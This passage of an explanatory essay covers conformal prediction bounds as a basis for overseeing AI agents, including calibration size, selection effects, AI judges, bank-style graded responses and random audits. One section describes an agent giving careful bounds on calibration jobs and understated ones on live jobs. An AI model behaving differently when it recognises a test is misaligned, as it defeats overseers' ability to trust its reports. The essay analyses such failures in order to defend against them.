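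Multiplying works best when a model's wider ranges also have larger errors. Otherwise, a few very narrow ranges that miss can produce a large q, which widens all the others. The stated width could be replaced with a better indicator of error, such as the confidence signal that *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) trains alongside a model's numeric estimates.

The correction also makes up for bias by widening the range. If a model's estimates are usually 20 points too low, a symmetric range has to extend at least 20 points upwards to contain most true values, and it then extends just as far downwards for no benefit. Calibrating the two ends separately would avoid some of this unneeded width, but it requires more calibration cases.

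### What 30 calibration cases can support

Hobor and colleagues calibrated each combination of model, reasoning effort and data source separately, using 30% of its answers. Each source had 100 questions, so each combination had at most 30 calibration cases. With 30 cases sorted from best to worst, the cutoff at the 95% level is case number ⌈0.95 × 31⌉ = 30, so the worst case sets the width for the whole combination.

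Coverage then averages 30/31, or 96.8%, if the scores have no ties. But it falls below 95% for about 21% of calibration sets and below 90% for about 4%. After the correction, coverage came close to 95% in most groups. Each of those checks used at most about 70 questions, so its standard error was at least about 2.6 points if true coverage was 95%.

The paper recommends at least 15 calibration cases per group, fewer than the 19 required for a finite 95% range. With 15 cases, using the largest score gives average coverage of 15/16, or 93.8%. The average shortfall is small, but nearly half of all calibration sets would leave coverage below 95%.

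Refusals further reduce the number of calibration cases. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave a usable answer to only about 45 of the 400 questions, which leaves about three calibration cases per source. A range based on the largest of three scores contains the truth only 75% of the time on average.

### When the questions change

A conformal correction adjusts a model's ranges by the amount they needed on one set of questions, and that amount varies greatly between sets. By the rough normal calculation in the previous section, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges on news questions needed to be about 1.3 times as wide. The survey ranges needed to be four to ten times as wide. A correction based on the news questions would leave the survey ranges much too narrow, and one based on the survey questions would make news forecasts too vague to be useful.

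The same thing can happen with a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ranges for ROC AUC were already about wide enough, so a correction fitted to them would do almost nothing for its OpenML ranges, which needed to be about twice as wide. A correction fitted to the OpenML ranges would roughly double the width of the ROC AUC ranges and raise their coverage to about 99%, far more than the 80% requested.

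A change of model, prompt or reasoning effort also calls for new calibration, because each can affect the width of the ranges and the size of the errors. Opus 4.5 gained 7 points from extra reasoning, so a margin fitted at low effort would probably be too wide at high effort. A developer could also invalidate a correction by updating a model without notice.

Calibrating on one randomly chosen question from each of many subjects could give ranges that contain the truth as often as stated on a new subject. If the new subject is exchangeable with the old ones, the rank argument works with subjects in place of cases. A finite 95% range would then need at least 19 subjects and a 90% range at least nine, however many questions each subject has. The four data sources that Hobor and colleagues used would be too few for either.

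## What an overseer could rely on

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run data-processing jobs on rented computers. Before each job, the agent states a 95% upper bound on the cost, and a program lets the job start only if the bound is at most $1,000. The program is the overseer here, but a person could also fill that role, and the bound could instead be on an error rate or physical harm. An upper bound is an interval with no lower end, so everything said about coverage applies to it.

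If an approved job costs more than $1,000, its bound was false. With correct marginal coverage, at most 5% of all proposed jobs have false bounds. So out of 1,000 proposals, on average at most 50 will be approved and then exceed the limit. The overseer can rely on this without understanding the agent or the jobs.

The guarantee is much weaker for the jobs that the program approves. If it approves 800 of the 1,000, the 50 false bounds could make up 6% of them. If it approves only 100, they could make up half. In general, the miss rate among approved jobs can be as high as α divided by the share approved. False bounds tend to be more common among approved jobs because an estimate that is far too low produces a low bound, and the program approves jobs with low bounds.

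Average coverage can also be high when coverage is poor for one group, such as the hospital's patients with the rare disease. Coverage doesn't limit the size of a miss either, so a false bound may be too low by one dollar or by a million.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains when it is best to act on such a guarantee. It considers a cautious decision-maker who wants the highest payoff that an action will deliver with, say, 95% probability. If a well-chosen prediction set has 95% coverage in every situation, this person can do just as well by considering only the outcomes in the set and choosing the action whose lowest payoff among them is highest. With marginal coverage, a similar result holds only on average across situations. An overseer with a marginal guarantee can therefore use it to justify a policy of approving jobs, but not any particular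 approval.

### The best of 20 plans

Agents often compare several plans and put forward the best one. Suppose an agent has 20 plans that would each save exactly $10,000. It estimates each saving with an independent error and subtracts a fixed margin to get a 95% lower bound. Each bound has a 5% chance of being false, which here means above $10,000. The agent then proposes the plan with the highest lower bound. If any of the 20 bounds is false, the highest one is, and the chance of that is

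1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Each bound has the coverage it should, but the one that reaches the overseer is false about two times in three.

The example is extreme because the plans are equally good, so only error determines their ranking. If the true savings vary as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, the chosen bound is false about 34% of the time. The figure also falls when the estimates share errors, down to 5% if all 20 are wrong by the same amount.

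The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% equally among the 20 plans and give each a 99.75% bound. The chance that any of the bounds is false is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%, however the errors are related. With normal errors, this makes the margins 71% larger, and a finite conformal bound at that level needs at least 399 calibration cases. The record also has to include the plans the agent discarded, so that the overseer knows how many it considered. If the agent considered 200 plans and mentioned 20, a correction for 20 is much too small.

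A more precise remedy adjusts for the way the choice was made. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug data in which prediction sets with a nominal miss rate of 1% were wrong for more than 30% of the compounds they declared active. Their method checks whether the selection rule would have picked each calibration case if it had been swapped with the selected new case. The cases that would have been picked form a *reference set*, and the margin comes from their errors alone. If the selection rule ignores the order of the calibration cases, the reference cases are exchangeable with the selected one even after the selection, so the rank argument works again.

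When an agent picks the plan with the highest estimate out of 20, the reference set contains the calibration plans whose estimates are higher than the runner-up's. A random plan from the same source has a 2 in 21 chance of being included, so on average the set would contain about 95 of 1,000 calibration plans, but only about 19 of 200. A finite 95% bound requires at least 19, so with 200 calibration plans the bound would often be infinite. A company that has always chosen one plan from 20 in the same way could instead calibrate on the plans it chose in the past.

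Some methods offer a weaker guarantee, a limit on the *false coverage rate*, which is the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the truth, counted as zero when no case is selected. Jin and Ren point out that with one new case at a time, any interval with marginal coverage meets this limit. If a monitor selects one case in ten as safe and half of its intervals for those cases are wrong, its false coverage rate is still only 5%, so a low rate doesn't mean an overseer can rely on the intervals for selected cases.

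*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) studies decisions in which each action has its own possible outcome and only the chosen action's outcome occurs. The decision-maker takes the action whose prediction set has the best worst case. Zheng and Jin require that set to contain the resulting outcome with 95% probability, a condition called *policy-coupled coverage*. The payoff is then at least as good as the stated worst case 95% of the time. They show why 95% coverage for each action separately isn't enough for this guarantee.

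Zheng and Jin prove that a cautious decision-maker gains nothing from the stronger guarantee of coverage under every possible rule for choosing actions, because the best prediction sets of either kind support equally good decisions. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, their method kept its coverage and led to better decisions than existing methods. Their method's guarantee is still an average over cases, so it fixes the problem of choosing among plans but not that of neglected groups.

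### Choosing the interval or the level

An agent can also select among intervals for a single plan, for example by running several models and reporting the narrowest result. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a way to do this safely. The choice may depend only weakly on the data, and each model has to start from a lower miss rate,

(α − τ) × e^(−η),

where η and τ measure how strongly the choice depends on the data. For a final miss rate of 10% with η = 0.5 and τ = 0, each model has to start at 6.1%.

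The overseer can also invalidate a coverage guarantee by choosing the confidence level after seeing the bounds, as *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains. Suppose a 99% bound comes out at $1,400, so the overseer asks for the 95% bound, then the 90% bound, and stops when one falls below $1,000. The paper's remedy is to use margins that are valid at all levels at once. With 1,000 calibration cases, a standard version makes every level correct to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An overseer who settled on a "95%" bound could then count on about 91% coverage.

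Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found this mistake in earlier work on safety regions, which are meant to contain every state that a moving system might reach. Earlier researchers had set the conformal error rate from the number of violations they observed. Dietrich and colleagues correct for this by allowing for every number of violations that could have occurred, but the correction weakens the guarantee. With no violations in 299 cases, it supports coverage of only about 97.1% at 95% confidence. Finding no misses in 299 fresh cases, without adjusting the region, supports 99% at the same confidence. A plain count is therefore better for an overseer who wants to know whether to trust a fixed bound.

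### Limiting the expected loss

An overseer may care more about the cost of misses than about their number. *Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the expected loss instead of the miss rate. The loss can be any quantity that has a known maximum B and never increases as the margin grows. The method picks the smallest margin for which

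(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most the target. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

To prove this, suppose someone knew the losses of all n + 1 cases and chose the smallest margin that brought their average down to the target. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss would be at most the target. In practice, the new case's loss is unknown, so the method uses the maximum, B, in its place. That can only make the margin larger, and a larger margin never increases the loss.

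For the data-processing jobs, the loss could be the amount by which the cost exceeds the stated bound, capped at $10,000. Suppose the company wants the loss to average at most $200 and has 199 past jobs. The total loss on those jobs can be at most 200 × $200 − $10,000 = $30,000, or about $151 per job. With 49 past jobs, the permitted total is zero, and with fewer, no margin satisfies the formula.

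The cap makes this method a poor fit for disasters. If a single job could lose $10 million, meeting the same $200 target would require at least 49,999 past jobs. An average loss of $200 could also mean losing $10,000 on one job in 50, which the company may find much worse than losing $200 on each. The guarantee covers the average across all proposals, so the approved ones can still lose more on average.

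### Intervals for scores from AI judges

Many developers use a language model as a judge to score other models' outputs. An overseer could block outputs with low scores, and a conformal interval around each score would show how far to trust it. In the studies below that make clear where their reference scores come from, the intervals cover human ratings, which may not reflect whether an output is correct or safe.

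In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, score summaries from 1 to 5. They built prediction sets meant to contain the average score of three human annotators, rounded to a whole number. The sets met the 90% coverage target for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. However, the sets for fluency and for factual consistency contained an average of 4.9 of the five possible scores, so they gave the user almost no information. The sets for relevance contained about three.

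Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a judge's score if the set has at most two values and considering a human check if it has all five. This is risky because a set with all five scores can't miss, so every miss falls among the smaller sets. If 80% of sets were full and 10% of all sets missed, half of the smaller ones would be wrong. Another risk is that all summaries for a given judge and criterion share one cutoff, so the size of a set depends only on the judge's score. With a cutoff of 1, a summary that scores 3 gets the set {2, 3, 4}, while one that scores 5 gets {4, 5}. The rule would then accept exactly the summaries that scored 1 or 5, and an overseer looking for good outputs would be trusting the judge's most favourable scores.

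Narrower intervals have come with lower coverage. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combined intervals from three judges. On reasoning tasks, one method's 90% intervals contained the human rating of overall quality only 71% to 79% of the time. Another method reached 96% to 97%, but its intervals spanned 3.0 to 3.8 of the scale's 4 points. Liu's theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage on average for random data splits like those used here, so the first method evidently didn't follow the procedure the theorem covers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found the same trade-off for a judge of images and text. Several methods covered nearly 100% with intervals that spanned almost the whole scale, while a method with narrower intervals covered 88%.

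Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, get more useful intervals by rating whole models instead of single answers. Judges compare a model's answers with those of other models, and the results give the model an Elo rating, as in chess. The interval aims to cover the rating that the model would get from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare pairs of answers. Kargi and Salinas state explicitly that the target is this human leaderboard and not some underlying skill. With 27 models for calibration and 28 for testing, 90% intervals had coverage of 92% to 96%, and typical widths were 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge. (A lead of 75 points means winning about 61% of comparisons.)

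Coverage fell to 71% when an old margin was applied to a newer collection of Arena votes, and to 82% when it was applied to votes from a French-language site. Recalibrating with human votes from the new source brought coverage back to about 94% in both cases. An overseer who relies on AI judges therefore needs people to keep supplying votes or scores.

### How bank supervisors respond to misses

Banking has a working example of oversight based on stated bounds. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, let banks use their own models to set the capital they hold against trading losses. Each day, the bank states its value-at-risk at the 99% level. Supervisors count the misses in the past 250 days, and the consequences depend on the bank's zone under a "traffic light" rule. The zone is green for up to four misses, yellow for five to nine, and red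 for ten or more.

Under the original rules, required capital was normally the average recent value-at-risk times a multiplier. The multiplier was 3 in the green zone, rose from 3.4 to 3.85 in the yellow zone, and was 4 in the red zone, where supervisors also presumed that the model was faulty. Kupiec's test only assesses the miss rate, whereas these rules also tie each result to a response known in advance.

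With only 250 days, the zones separate good models from mediocre ones poorly. If misses are independent, the binomial formula gives these chances:

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage misses twice as often as permitted but still stays in the green zone in 44% of years, while an accurate model leaves it in about one year in nine. A graded response therefore makes sense. A yellow result brings a modest increase in capital, which is tolerable if the result was bad luck, and an accurate model almost never lands in the red zone.

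The capital rule also penalizes banks for bounds that are too high or too low. A bound that is too high directly raises the capital a bank must hold, and one that is too low leads to more misses, which raise the multiplier. But the penalty for misses was too small to remove the incentive to understate bounds. If losses are normally distributed and a bank passes off its 95% bound as a 99% bound, the stated bound is 29% lower than the true one, while the average multiplier rises only from 3.05 to 3.94. The bank therefore needs about 9% less capital than an honest one, so the rule also has to rely on the threat that supervisors will intervene. An AI developer that profits from approvals would have a similar reason to state low bounds, so an overseer's penalties for misses have to cost the developer more than the extra approvals are worth.

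### When a system can recognise a test

Every guarantee so far uses cases with known outcomes to predict performance on cases whose outcomes are unknown. None of these guarantees holds if the system can tell test cases from live ones and answers them differently. Suppose an agent gives careful bounds on every calibration job but bounds half as high on live jobs. The calibration errors then carry no information about the live errors. A larger calibration set doesn't fix this, and neither does calibrating by group or adjusting for selection.

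A model may behave differently on test questions without any intention to deceive. Test questions may be shorter and tidier than real ones, or concern events from a particular year, and the model may have learned to handle such questions differently. Outside AI, Volkswagen did this deliberately, selling diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls for them. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road.

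An overseer can never be sure that tests are indistinguishable from real jobs, although making them more realistic helps. A *random audit* avoids this problem by using the real jobs themselves. After the system has issued its bounds, the overseer picks some of the jobs at random and checks their outcomes. Because the jobs are picked only after the system has answered, it cannot tell which ones will be audited. The random draw makes the audited jobs exchangeable with the rest, regardless of the system's information or objectives.

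Suppose the agent runs 10,000 jobs in a month and the company then audits 299 of them at random. If it finds no misses, it can claim at least 99% coverage for the month at 95% confidence. This holds even for a hostile system, as long as the system can't predict the draw, alter its recorded bounds or influence how the company measures the outcomes. The result applies only to that month's jobs, because a system that has behaved well for a year can still change.

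Audits can also easily miss rare failures. If ten of the 10,000 bounds are false, an audit of 300 jobs has a 26% chance of including at least one. If the only false bound is on the one job that can ruin the company, the chance of including it is 3%. The company should check high-stakes jobs much more often, or check all of them, and weight the results to correct for this when estimating the overall miss rate.

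### Conditions for relying on a bound

An overseer has good reason to rely on a system's bounds if new labels keep arriving from live cases, the cases to check are chosen at random, and a failed check changes what the system may do. The coverage guarantee must also hold for the cases the overseer acts on. If the overseer sees only the best plan, or approves only jobs with low bounds, coverage should be measured among those chosen plans or approved jobs.

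The obvious objection to these checks is their cost. Zhou and colleagues note that labelling new data tends to be slow and expensive, and that in some fields, such as fraud detection, the data keep changing because fraudsters adapt. The cost varies greatly with the outcome being checked. Checking a computing bill costs almost nothing, while checking a medical report takes an expert's time. At $50 per check, 300 checks a month cost $15,000, or $1.50 per job if the agent runs 10,000 jobs. A company with 100 jobs a month would have to check every job for three months to get 299 results, so it can't support a 99% claim quickly, however much it spends. It could settle for a 90% claim, which takes 29 checks without a miss.

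Delay can be harder to fix than the cost of auditing, because spending more on auditors doesn't shorten the wait. If the outcome of a job becomes known after three months, an agent that runs 10,000 jobs a month will have started 30,000 jobs under a faulty bound before the first outcome is known. The overseer can limit the damage by capping the total amount at stake in jobs whose outcomes are still unknown. It can also monitor the inputs for shifts, although this misses changes that affect only the outcomes.

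An alarm is useful only if someone has decided beforehand what it triggers. Stopping a system disrupts the work of people who depend on it, so they will be tempted to explain the alarm away. Graded steps make a response more likely. After a few extra misses, the overseer might lower the cost limit from $1,000 to $500 and double the audit rate. After many misses, the overseer might require a person to approve every job until new calibration cases are available. The early steps must cause little disruption because bad luck will sometimes trigger them, just as it puts about one accurate bank in nine in the yellow zone each year.

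Some harms are too rare or too severe for an overseer to rely on checking bounds against outcomes. To support a claim that a bound fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor needs 29,956 checks without a miss, and if each failure could kill people, nobody should collect that evidence by letting the system run. In these cases, the overseer has to restrict what the system can do so that a false bound can't lead to the harm.
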